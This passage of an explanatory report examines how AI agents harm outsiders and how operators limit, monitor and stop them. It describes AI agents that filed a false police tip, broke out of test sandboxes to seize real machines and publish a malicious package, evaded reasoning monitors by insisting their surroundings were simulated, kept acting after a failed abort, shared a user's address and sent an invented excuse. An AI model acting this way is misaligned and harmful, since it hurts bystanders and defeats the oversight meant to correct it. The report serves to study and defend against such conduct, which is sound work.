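5. It looks up whether the action is reversible. The council lets applicants withdraw for a week, so the proposal passes. If applications were final, the engine would hold this one for a person to approve.
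6. The harness sends the form, using a login that works only for the charity's own account, and saves a record.

The same set-up handles other proposals with varying success.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Send a tip through a police website | Blocked, because the address is not on the allowlist |
| Apply for a second stall | Blocked by the limit of one application |
| Cancel another charity's stall | Blocked, because no rule permits cancellations |
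| The same, after the operator permits cancellations | Sent, unless a rule or the council's server checks whose stall it is |
| Apply for a stall and falsely claim that the council promised a discount | Sent |

The engine blocks the police tip without understanding murder inquiries, and it would do so as reliably on the fortieth step as on the first. It can't catch the false claim, because that form passes all its checks.

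In the fourth row, which repeats the gym case, the operator adds a sensible permission so that the agent can cancel the charity's own booking, but it also covers everybody else's bookings. To close the gap, somebody has to write a rule that checks whether the charity owns each booking, and the engine can apply that rule only if the website supplies the owner's identity.

Reversibility needs similar care. OpenAI's 2025 edition prefers actions that the agent can undo by itself to ones that the user would have to undo. An outsider may need something else. The charity's agent could withdraw its application in a second, but a rival that had already been turned away for lack of space might by then have made other plans. A draft that nobody has received is reversible for everyone, and an email with an apology after it is not. (The impact penalties described earlier also try to favor reversible steps,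 but through the agent's score instead of a separate check.)

Finally, an operator should check that the limits work by trying a forbidden action on a test account before relying on them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Snyk in which agents' configured boundaries were not enforced when the software ran.

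### How much harm the checks prevent, and at what price

The clearest figures on how much limits reduce an agent's usefulness come from work on hijacking. CaMeL is a system that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text, so that a malicious web page can't add steps. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks involving email, banking and travel. The agent completed 77% of tasks under provable security guarantees with CaMeL, compared with 84% without any defence. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee of that strength.

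Rule engines can also stop dangerous actions that no attacker has planted. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets operators write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by a language model identified about 87% of the risky code. These results are good, but they concern recognised kinds of danger, which rules handle best.

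In the Anthropic break-ins, the same check on risky actions would have blocked most of what Claude Mythos 5 did but very little of what the unreleased research model did.

None of these studies measures harm to outsiders separately. They mainly measure successful attacks, unsafe actions and finished tasks, and an agent that finishes its task by taking a place from a stranger scores well on task completion.

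### Allowlists, denylists and the wrong person

The charity's engine works as an allowlist. To compare it with a denylist, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would harm somebody.

| Kind of action | Number | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the operator foresaw it | 900 | Allows | Allows |
| Harmless, but unforeseen | 80 | Allows | Blocks |
| Harmful, and the operator foresaw it | 8 | Blocks | Blocks |
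| Harmful and unforeseen | 8 | Allows | Blocks |
| Permitted action aimed at the wrong person | 4 | Allows | Allows |

The allowlist stops 16 of the 20 harmful actions and the denylist stops 8. But the allowlist also blocks 80 harmless actions, or ten for each of the 8 additional harms it prevents.

The allowlist blocks about 8% of harmless actions, but it interrupts a larger share of tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and the blocks fall at random, only about 18% of tasks will finish without an interruption. In practice, more would finish, because the same missing permissions cause many of the blocks, and adding a few permissions would prevent most of them. But each added permission could repeat the mistake with the cancellations. After a month of adding permissions in response to complaints, an allowlist can become nearly as permissive as a denylist.

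Whether preventing one harm is worth ten interruptions depends on the harm and on who is judging. The operator experiences all 80 interruptions but may never hear about the 8 people who were spared. An operator who considers only his own convenience will choose the denylist.

Many operators could reasonably combine a denylist with an allowlist. Reading public pages rarely hurts anyone, so a denylist may be enough for that. Sending, publishing, paying and cancelling all affect other people, and there are few enough of these actions that an allowlist is manageable. Reading can still invade someone's privacy, and OpenAI's 2025 edition points out that even a request to fetch a page can leak personal data if the address contains it.

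Neither list catches the four actions in the last row. An agent with permission to email customers sends one customer's invoice to another. An agent allowed to post reviews posts a bad one about the wrong plumber. The tool and the address are both permitted, and the harm comes entirely from choosing the wrong person. Rules can narrow the risk, for example by allowing an invoice to go only to the address on the matching order, but no database shows whom a review should be about.

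Better security research will not necessarily close this gap, because of how researchers define success. Qu and colleagues want an agent's actions to reflect its user's intent faithfully from start to finish. They set out four conditions for this:

- Every action must trace back to an instruction from the real user.
- Sensitive data must not flow to unauthorised places.
- Irrelevant text must not sway the agent's judgement.
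- Each tool must do only what it claims to do.

None of the existing systems examined meets all four. CaMeL fully meets the first two, and Progent, a tool that enforces least-privilege rules on each action, meets parts of them.

An agent could meet all these conditions and still take the gym member off the waiting list. The action served Bird's request, leaked nothing, involved no trickery and used the booking system's own cancel function. This is not a flaw in Qu and colleagues' argument, which is explicitly concerned with attacks, but it means an operator can buy an excellent security product that gives outsiders little added protection.

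### Defences at the other end

A website can protect its users without knowing anything about an agent's instructions or training. The gym's server could have let only the booking's owner cancel it. A single fix by the supplier would have covered every gym it serves and stopped human cheats as well. Such limits have to be on the server, because agents can bypass the web page.

Sites that have to accept messages from strangers face a harder problem. Projects like matplotlib require human involvement in AI-written contributions, but this rule depends on contributors being honest about how they work, so it turns away newcomers who admit to using an agent more reliably than those who hide it. Volunteers also have to enforce the rule, and one of them, Scott Shambaugh, was the subject of a hostile article for doing so.

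Spam filters spare people some of the work of checking messages, but they may discard real ones. Suppose a police force receives 1,000 genuine tips and 20 invented by agents, and its filter catches 95% of the invented tips but also discards 1% of the genuine ones. The filter removes 19 false tips and loses 10 genuine ones, some of which may have come from the only witness to a crime. The force might be better off without it. If agents sent 2,000 false tips instead, the filter would remove 1,900 of them and still lose only 10 genuine ones, and the force could hardly manage without it.

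Rate limits cap how much one visitor can do in a given time. They work well against floods of requests but don't stop a single harmful request, which was enough to cause the harm at the gym. The agents that took over a German wiki left about 18,000 posts there. With a limit of five posts an hour, one agent would have needed 150 days to write them, but 1,200 agents (the number in the Hugging Face test), each connecting from a different address, would have needed three hours.

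Agent identification could make all of these defences more precise. In one common design, the operator keeps a secret digital key and publishes a matching one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published one to check the signature. The site could then let agents read pages but not submit forms, or give each operator a single limit for all its agents. It would also know whom to contact with a complaint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a priority of a standards programme announced in February 2026, as Shapira and colleagues note. A signature proves who runs an agent, but not that the person running it approved what it did, so Bird's agent could still have signed its cancellation request.

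Identification also depends on cooperation from the people whose agents cause trouble. Nothing obliges a hobbyist to sign requests from a home computer, and without a signature, an agent using an ordinary browser can look much like a person. Reid and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix because the open internet has no common authority. A company that governs all the agents in a system can impose a rule, and companies that share a marketplace can agree on one, but controls on the open internet depend on public infrastructure and collective action that no single organisation can supply.

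Until such infrastructure exists, each recipient has to arrange its own protection. A large company can add the cost to its security budget, but a volunteer project has to use its members' free time, and a small gym has to wait for its supplier. The people who save money by running an agent with few restrictions contribute nothing to this protection, much like a factory that doesn't pay for the damage its soot causes.

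Recipients often shift the burden to other people. Claude was able to send a tip to the police in Philadelphia because their form didn't require a name. Requiring a verified phone number would probably have stopped it, but it would also deter a neighbour who has never used an AI agent, saw the killing and is afraid of the killer.

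## Monitoring for harm outside the organisation

When limits on an agent fail, somebody has to notice the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic had a transcript of everything the model received, wrote and did, and the police website had the tip itself, marked as spam. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until then, but they could then find it in the website's records.

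### Who holds the evidence

An agent's work leaves traces in four main places, and different organisations often hold them.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text | Developer or operator | What the agent was doing, in the model's words | Whether those words are accurate |
| Tool calls | Whoever runs the harness | Each request and the reply | Who the request affected |
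| Network traffic | Whoever runs the machine or network | Which outside addresses the agent contacted | What it did there, if the connection was encrypted |
| The receiving system's records | The outside organisation | What changed, and under which account | That an agent was responsible, and why |

The model's text is the easiest of these to follow because it often includes written reasoning about the next step, but it can also mislead. Anthropic used its own incidents to test monitors that read this reasoning. The monitors caught all the incidents except the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, which they would have missed because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

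This record may also become less reliable in the longer term. This spring, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained a model on the model's own reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide how it reached a decision, which would make the reasoning text worse evidence.

Tool calls are more reliable evidence than the model's text because they show which action the model requested, such as cancelling a booking, whatever it wrote beforehand. But a cancellation request may contain only a booking number, which doesn't show that the booking belongs to a third party.

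Network logs are most useful in a test that should have no internet connection, because any contact with an outside address means something has gone wrong. Anthropic conceded in July that it and its evaluation partner, Irregular, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs are much less informative when an agent works on the open web, because contacting outside addresses is part of its job.

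The receiving system's records are useful because the agent didn't write them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, points out that AI companies can see what their agents requested, but only the organisation on the other end can see what the requests did. It recommends checking an agent's report of what it did against these records, and watching identity logs, which show which account or access token carried out each action. This is good advice for a company with a security team, but a small gym may keep few logs.

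### From a cheap filter to a person

Nobody can read everything that agents write, so monitoring usually happens in stages:

1. *Filter.* A simple program checks every transcript for crude signs, such as a public web address.
2. *Review by a model.* A language model reads whatever the filter picked out and judges whether anything went wrong.
3. *Human judgement.* A person examines the cases that still look bad.
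4. *Response.* The organisation stops the agent, fixes the cause and contacts anyone affected.

After finding a fourth break-in in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts this way. The filter sent 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe.

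The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging. But Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like, so the result doesn't show how well the search would find unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

Each stage can miss a harmful transcript. Suppose the filter catches 99% of harmful transcripts, the model recognises 90% of those, and the human reviewer agrees 90% of the time. Only about 80% of harmful transcripts then lead to a response, and nobody reviews the ones the filter missed.

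False alarms are also a problem. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, it would send human reviewers about 9,200 false alarms. The four incidents involved seven runs, so there would be roughly 1,300 false alarms for each of those runs. Reviewers could easily start to assume that the next alarm is false too, and Anthropic's reviewers did wrongly dismiss some warnings about faulty training environments.

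Monitoring may correctly detect harm but too late to prevent it. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, so a nightly review would have found it only after it was gone. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews a random 1% of its transcripts, there is a 99% chance that it will miss a single bad run.

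Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that labels actions as acceptable or suspicious, to its evaluations. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the break-ins. An alarm for unexpected internet access would not have caught the police tip, though, because the model in that test was meant to have internet access.

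### Why each search found something different

Anthropic started searching 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests for break-ins on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence had been available for about three months before Anthropic looked for it.

That search missed the January break-in. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to do the searching, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is to conduct an independent investigation.

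The cases that Anthropic reported in October escaped for other reasons. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's description of how its search widened:

| Stage of the review | Where Anthropic looked | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Cybersecurity tests meant to have no internet access | Break-ins |
| Next | Many other situations in which Claude could reach the internet, including tests that allowed it | Incidents about as severe as the break-ins |
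| Last | The same wider range | Less severe actions on real websites that Anthropic had not intended |

The police tip happened five days before the July search began, but in a different kind of test. The visa forms were older, and PJ Media reports that a State Department official dates most of them to August 2025.

The 481 million transcripts included many tests outside cybersecurity, so the tip may well have been among them. If it was, a reviewer looking for break-ins could have read it and rightly moved on, because it did not involve one. Anthropic's statement in September that it had found nothing else "of similar or worse severity" could therefore be accurate even if its review had passed over a false witness statement in a murder inquiry.

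A false tip is also harder to search for than a break-in. Stolen passwords and attack code look suspicious in almost any transcript, but the tip was a few polite sentences entered in a public form, and the website accepted them. To recognise the harm, a reviewer had to know that the website was real, that someone might act on the tip, and that the model had made it up.

### Delays, and who noticed first

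Developers took different amounts of time to find incidents and to tell the people affected. The table shows the total time from each incident to the first notice.

| Incident | When it happened | Time until the developer gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | 81 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 84 days |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | About three to four months |
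| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | At least six months |
| First visa applications | August 2025 | More than 13 months |

TechRadar gives 72 days for the police tip and 84 for the Medicare portal, but the 72 days ended when Anthropic found the tip and the 84 ended when OpenAI notified the Australian government. Adding the nine days between finding the tip and reporting it brings the first delay to 81 days, almost equal to the second. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH. Most of that delay came before the tip was found, so faster reporting alone would have helped less than faster detection.

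For the visa forms, a White House statement quoted by Ghaffary dates the discovery to late September, and PJ Media reports that Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October. Here too, nearly all the delay came before the discovery.

If organisations learn of harm late, they may already have deleted the evidence. TechRadar reports that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Under that policy, the police would have had nine days left to examine their records, and the Australian government would have had six. Any log of the first visa applications would have been deleted about a year before Anthropic called. The same article reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

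The people affected were seldom the first to notice. Anthropic contacted the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and the two it could reach had not detected the activity. Anthropic later says that none of the three had detected it, presumably because the third hadn't contacted Anthropic either. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip, which their website's software had filed as spam. PyPI, the public library that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package, removed the package automatically. Both systems limited the harm without alerting anybody that an AI company's test had gone wrong.

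Hugging Face is an important exception. It disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face is a technology company, and it had hundreds of attackers.

Only one of the five organisations noticed by itself, or one of four excluding the organisation that Anthropic couldn't reach. The sample is tiny and skewed, because most of these cases are public as a result of a developer finding them in its own transcripts. If a business notices strange activity but doesn't know that an agent caused it, the case looks like ordinary hacking or a software fault and isn't counted here.

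Independent researchers sometimes find incidents that both the organisation running the agents and the affected third party have missed or kept quiet, as they did with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. The Next Web mentions researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. Researchers can find such incidents only when the agents leave evidence in public view.

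### How often does it happen?

Nobody knows how often agents harm third parties. METR keeps a collection of incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The collection contained 44 cases by May 2026, according to Mint.

That rule suits research on whether agents obey their users, but it leaves out harm to strangers that benefits the user, such as the calculation on the university's server or the high prices in the pricing simulations. The collection also can't include incidents that nobody has noticed or made public. The count of 44 predates the developers' large disclosures, which began in July.

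Deciding what is "clearly" against a user's intentions is also hard. Mint describes a reviewer, Matt Robb, whose Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb was surprised, but then realised he had set the agent's permission to "Always".

Other counts depend just as much on their counting rules. According to TechRadar, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests between July and October. The article's author puts the real number at over 80 and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. His tally is unofficial, and he sells security services to potential victims, though that doesn't make him wrong. Depending on the rule, the 20 visa applications could reasonably count as one incident, two or 20.

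Anthropic's two searches also give very different rates of bad runs. The July search found six among 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The larger search covered 481 million transcripts, including seven bad runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The larger pool included training runs and logs from subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task), and many of those transcripts had little chance of affecting a stranger, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models had become thousands of times safer. Neither rate predicts how often bad runs happen when customers use agents for ordinary work.

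*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's routine monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent may need dozens of them for one task. If the rate were 0.01% and the events were independent, about 1 in 500 tasks of 20 completions each would include a circumvention. The true rate could be well below 0.01%, which is an upper limit on what the monitors found, or above it, because they could count only what they detected. Many circumventions also harm no one.

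Harm to outsiders can matter even when it is very rare. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and harm an outsider in 1 of every 10,000, they cause 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. A developer who tries 1,000 tasks before release has about a 90% chance of seeing no incident. An operator who gives an agent 20 tasks a day will wait an average of 500 days for the first one. Almost every operator could therefore honestly report that the agent has never hurt anybody.

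Some incidents are probably still unknown. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that an AI systems expert told Reuters he suspects the leading companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. He gave no number, but his suspicion is easy to believe because one break-in stayed hidden from January to August.

### Problems that NIST left open

The US standards institute NIST studied monitoring before most of these incidents came to light. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It reports broad agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after release, but few proven methods for doing so. Tests before release can't reproduce everything that happens in real use, and a model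 may respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

Anyone investigating the 2026 cases would have met several of the problems they list. One is the difficulty of keeping logs across systems run by different organisations. In the break-ins, Anthropic supplied the models, Irregular supplied the test environments, and the companies whose systems the models entered had their own records. Another is that organisations share too little information about incidents. The police had an anonymous false tip, and nothing on the form would have led them to Anthropic.

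Rao and colleagues also leave open how often to monitor and how much checking to leave to software. The answer depends on the action. A daily check may be enough for an email draft that waits overnight for approval, but a package needs a check before it is published. Human reviewers can't examine millions of transcripts, but fully automatic monitoring keeps repeating the same mistake if its criteria are wrong.

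Another open question is how to reduce the burden that monitoring puts on users. Unlike users, who know they are using an AI system, people who only receive an agent's messages may not know there is anything to monitor.

The institute sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question: whether a system works as intended, provides steady service, is transparent and of high quality for the people who deal with it, resists attacks and misuse, follows the rules that apply to it, and promotes human flourishing. A bystander's loss could come under several of these, but none of the questions is directly about whether the system has harmed a particular person outside the system.

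## When an agent should ask or stop

Monitoring usually finds harm after the agent has acted. An agent can prevent some harm by abandoning the task, or by pausing before acting and passing the decision to a person with the authority to make it, which engineers call escalation. Both have drawbacks, and asking too often can make that person review requests less carefully.

### A rule for asking

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that is unauthorised with probability p. If the action is unauthorised, taking it causes harm H. Asking first causes a loss c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. Assume for now that the reviewer always judges correctly.

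- If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is p × H.
- If the agent asks, it costs c. The reviewer refuses anything unauthorised, so no harm follows.

An agent should ask before acting when the probability that the action is unauthorised, multiplied by the harm it would then do, is greater than the burden of asking. The benefits of an authorised action don't affect this choice, because the action goes ahead whether or not the agent asks.

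An agent should ask the user before acting when pH is greater than c, where p is the probability of a mistake, H is the harm the mistake would do, and c is the burden of asking. If p is 0.01 and c is 2, the agent should ask when H is above 200. If a mistake would do 20 units of harm to the user and 480 to an outsider, H is 500 and pH is 5, so the agent asks. If the designer counts only the harm to the user, H is 20 and pH is 0.2, so the agent acts without asking.

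In this example, the user loses 2 and gains 0.2 from each question, so a user who thinks only of himself would rationally turn the questions off. The outsider gains 4.8 from each question but has no access to the settings.

The agent also has to estimate p, and its estimate can be badly wrong. When Anthropic replayed the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system, and the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. This follow-up was leading, so the model might not have reached that answer unprompted. Still, it would be easy to make an agent name the source of its permission before it does anything risky.

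### When approval becomes a habit

If the reviewer catches only a fraction r of unauthorised actions, asking prevents an expected harm of r × pH and is worthwhile only if that exceeds c. With pH at 5 and c at 2, the reviewer has to catch more than 40% of unauthorised actions.

Human reviewers may approve most of the dangerous actions they are shown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission prompt. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automatic check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

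At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking in the example above would prevent 0.68 of expected harm but impose a burden of 2. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have tired faster than someone guarding a real project. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less decisively. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is more telling, although plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

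Many people stop answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber puts the share above 40% by the 750th session.

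User review fails partly because approval prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the software approve everything. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge, for example because it showed a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do. Similarly, a prompt that shows only a command and a booking number doesn't show how approval would affect a stranger on a waiting list.

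Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another had an automatic reviewer decide for them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

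The people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who approved every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they tended to say yes. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. Too many prompts can't explain why this group blocked less, since it saw fewer of them. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already been careful, but the study compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the reason.

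An r this low doesn't by itself justify acting, because the outsider then bears nearly all the expected loss. The agent can instead drop the action, which gives up whatever the action was worth. In the example, dropping the action is better than taking it if it is worth less than about 5 to the user. If it is worth more, the operator needs a better reviewer.

### The keyboard sale

Software can also treat one approval as permission for all similar actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference, because people may click from habit or because they need to get on with their work.

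In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. One was a keyboard priced at CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which was based on his screenshots. (The $600 offer that Mint reports is probably a mistake.) During set-up, Muse let him allow automatic messages to buyers either once or always, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. He expected Muse to check with him before it accepted any offer.

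Muse accepted an offer from a buyer named Usman, sent him Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup without telling Robb. Usman arrived at about 9:15 with his wife and daughter. At 9:27 he received an automatic message that read, "Yep I'm here!" He gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology in Robb's name, with an invented excuse about being held up, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*. It told Robb what had happened only afterwards.

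Meta said that it had found no breach of Robb's privacy settings, and Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly. Both sides have a point, since Robb had permitted messages but apparently thought he was only handing over the typing. The permission also let the agent make commitments for him, because a message can accept an offer, reveal an address or claim that somebody is at home.

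Under the rule, asking would have been the better choice. Robb would only have had to glance at his phone, and since nobody had checked whether he was in, there was a good chance of a wasted trip. Meta had considered this trade-off. Its executives told Axios that prompts for every small action lead people to approve them reflexively (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse's permissions can therefore be as narrow as a single transaction, and it is supposed to seek approval for more sensitive actions, which surely include giving a stranger someone's home address.

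Robb told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked some friends to test it. Politis reports that Muse gave the address to five more people. This may be because his order was only another message to the model and did not change the "always" setting or the template.

### Asking on someone else's behalf

Robb could speak for himself about his keyboard and his address, but the person who answers an agent's prompt often has no right to give away what belongs to others. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it.

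An attentive reviewer can still approve almost every action that harms outsiders. If an action benefits the user by 10 and harms a stranger by 480, a selfish user will read the prompt carefully and approve it. In the gym case, Andrew Bird tried to reverse the cancellation, so he would probably have refused if the agent had asked first. A less scrupulous member might have agreed, which would have been misuse, but at least an identifiable person would have made the decision.

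Sometimes the agent can ask the outsider, for example whether a colleague minds moving a meeting that is in the way. If the agent can't reach the people affected, it is better to ask someone with a duty to them, such as a clinic manager in the case of patients, than the person who wants the task done. A user can also save his attention for work that affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves his own coding to the automatic check but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews other teams' code.

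### When too many cars asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo plausibly attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself, but it does not report how many cars waited or for how long.

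A backlog can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and an outage raises the number they receive from 5 a minute to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Testing one car would not reveal this problem, because staff would answer its request immediately.

The drivers stuck behind a waiting taxi are bystanders too, so their delay counts towards c. The value of c therefore depends on where the agent waits and how many other agents are asking at the same time. If c rises from 2 to 10 while pH stays at 5, then under the rule the agent should no longer ask.

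Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It said the confirmation procedure dated from its early, cautious deployment, and that it would give the cars information about outages so they could cross "more decisively". If the cars ask for confirmation less often, queues will be shorter, but there will be one less check at junctions where the lights are out. The check was not foolproof, since remote workers can make mistakes, as one did about a school bus three weeks later.

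Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Remote staff might be unreachable during one, and every car would need a safe way to proceed or stop without them.

### The test that a model could not quit

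In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a security exercise when it accidentally gave the target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off its access to the target. The model recognised the problem and used a command to abort the task, but the command failed because of a configuration error in the evaluation software. Anthropic found seven more attempts to give up later in the record.

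The model looked for other permitted ways to reach its target, then explored its surroundings and found a route to the internet. Through it, the model reached the third party's machine and used a password in a file there to gain full control. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget.

A working abort command would probably have ended the run before it affected anyone outside. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of its four incidents, largely because the model tried to stop. But the broken command doesn't fully excuse what followed, because the model could have stopped acting without it. The model raised the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and it questioned whether it had permission in none of them.

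### What a working stop needs

An agent's harness keeps calling the model until it receives a signal that the task is over. If that signal fails, the model has to produce more output, which may be another attempt at the task. An operator can test beforehand whether the signal works by giving the agent an impossible task in a sealed environment and seeing whether the run ends.

An agent that has the option to stop is unlikely to use it if training gave no reward for stopping and so taught it to persist. Too much reward for stopping can teach it to give up too early. Suppose success earns 1, an honest stop earns 0.3 and failure earns nothing. An agent with a 20% chance of success would average only 0.2 by continuing, so it will learn to abandon hard tasks that it might have finished. Some models already invent excuses for giving up, as Mythos 5 did in 18.6% of the training episodes that Anthropic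 flagged for biased reasoning.

Anthropic's training environments with legitimate obstacles largely avoid this, because their designers know the task is impossible and can reward stopping only in those cases. Anthropic no longer thinks these environments were particularly responsible for making the model lazy.

Stopping must also leave things in a safe state. For an agent writing email, an unsent draft is usually safe. For a car, staying put can block a street, and pulling over can be far worse, as it was for the woman under the Cruise taxi. When a task has several steps, the agent should plan them so that it can stop safely partway through. If an agent moving ten patients to new appointments cancels all the old ones first and then stops, ten people have no appointment. If it books each new slot before cancelling the old one, stopping leaves at most one patient with two appointments, which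 a receptionist can easily sort out.

Finally, an agent that stops needs someone to receive its report. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is sensible while the user is at the desk, but the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An agent that stops in the middle of the night needs someone on duty to contact, or permission to wait until morning. Its report should also mention any commitments it has made to other people. If Muse had stopped after arranging the pickup and told nobody, Usman would still have made the trip.

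### Experiments with quitting and refusal

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave language-model agents an explicit option to quit when a situation was risky or unclear. On ToolEmu, a set of tasks with simulated tools, this made the agents substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. The result is encouraging for such a simple change, but it comes from one benchmark. The paper also describes quitting as crude, since a clarifying question would often resolve the doubt and let the agent finish.

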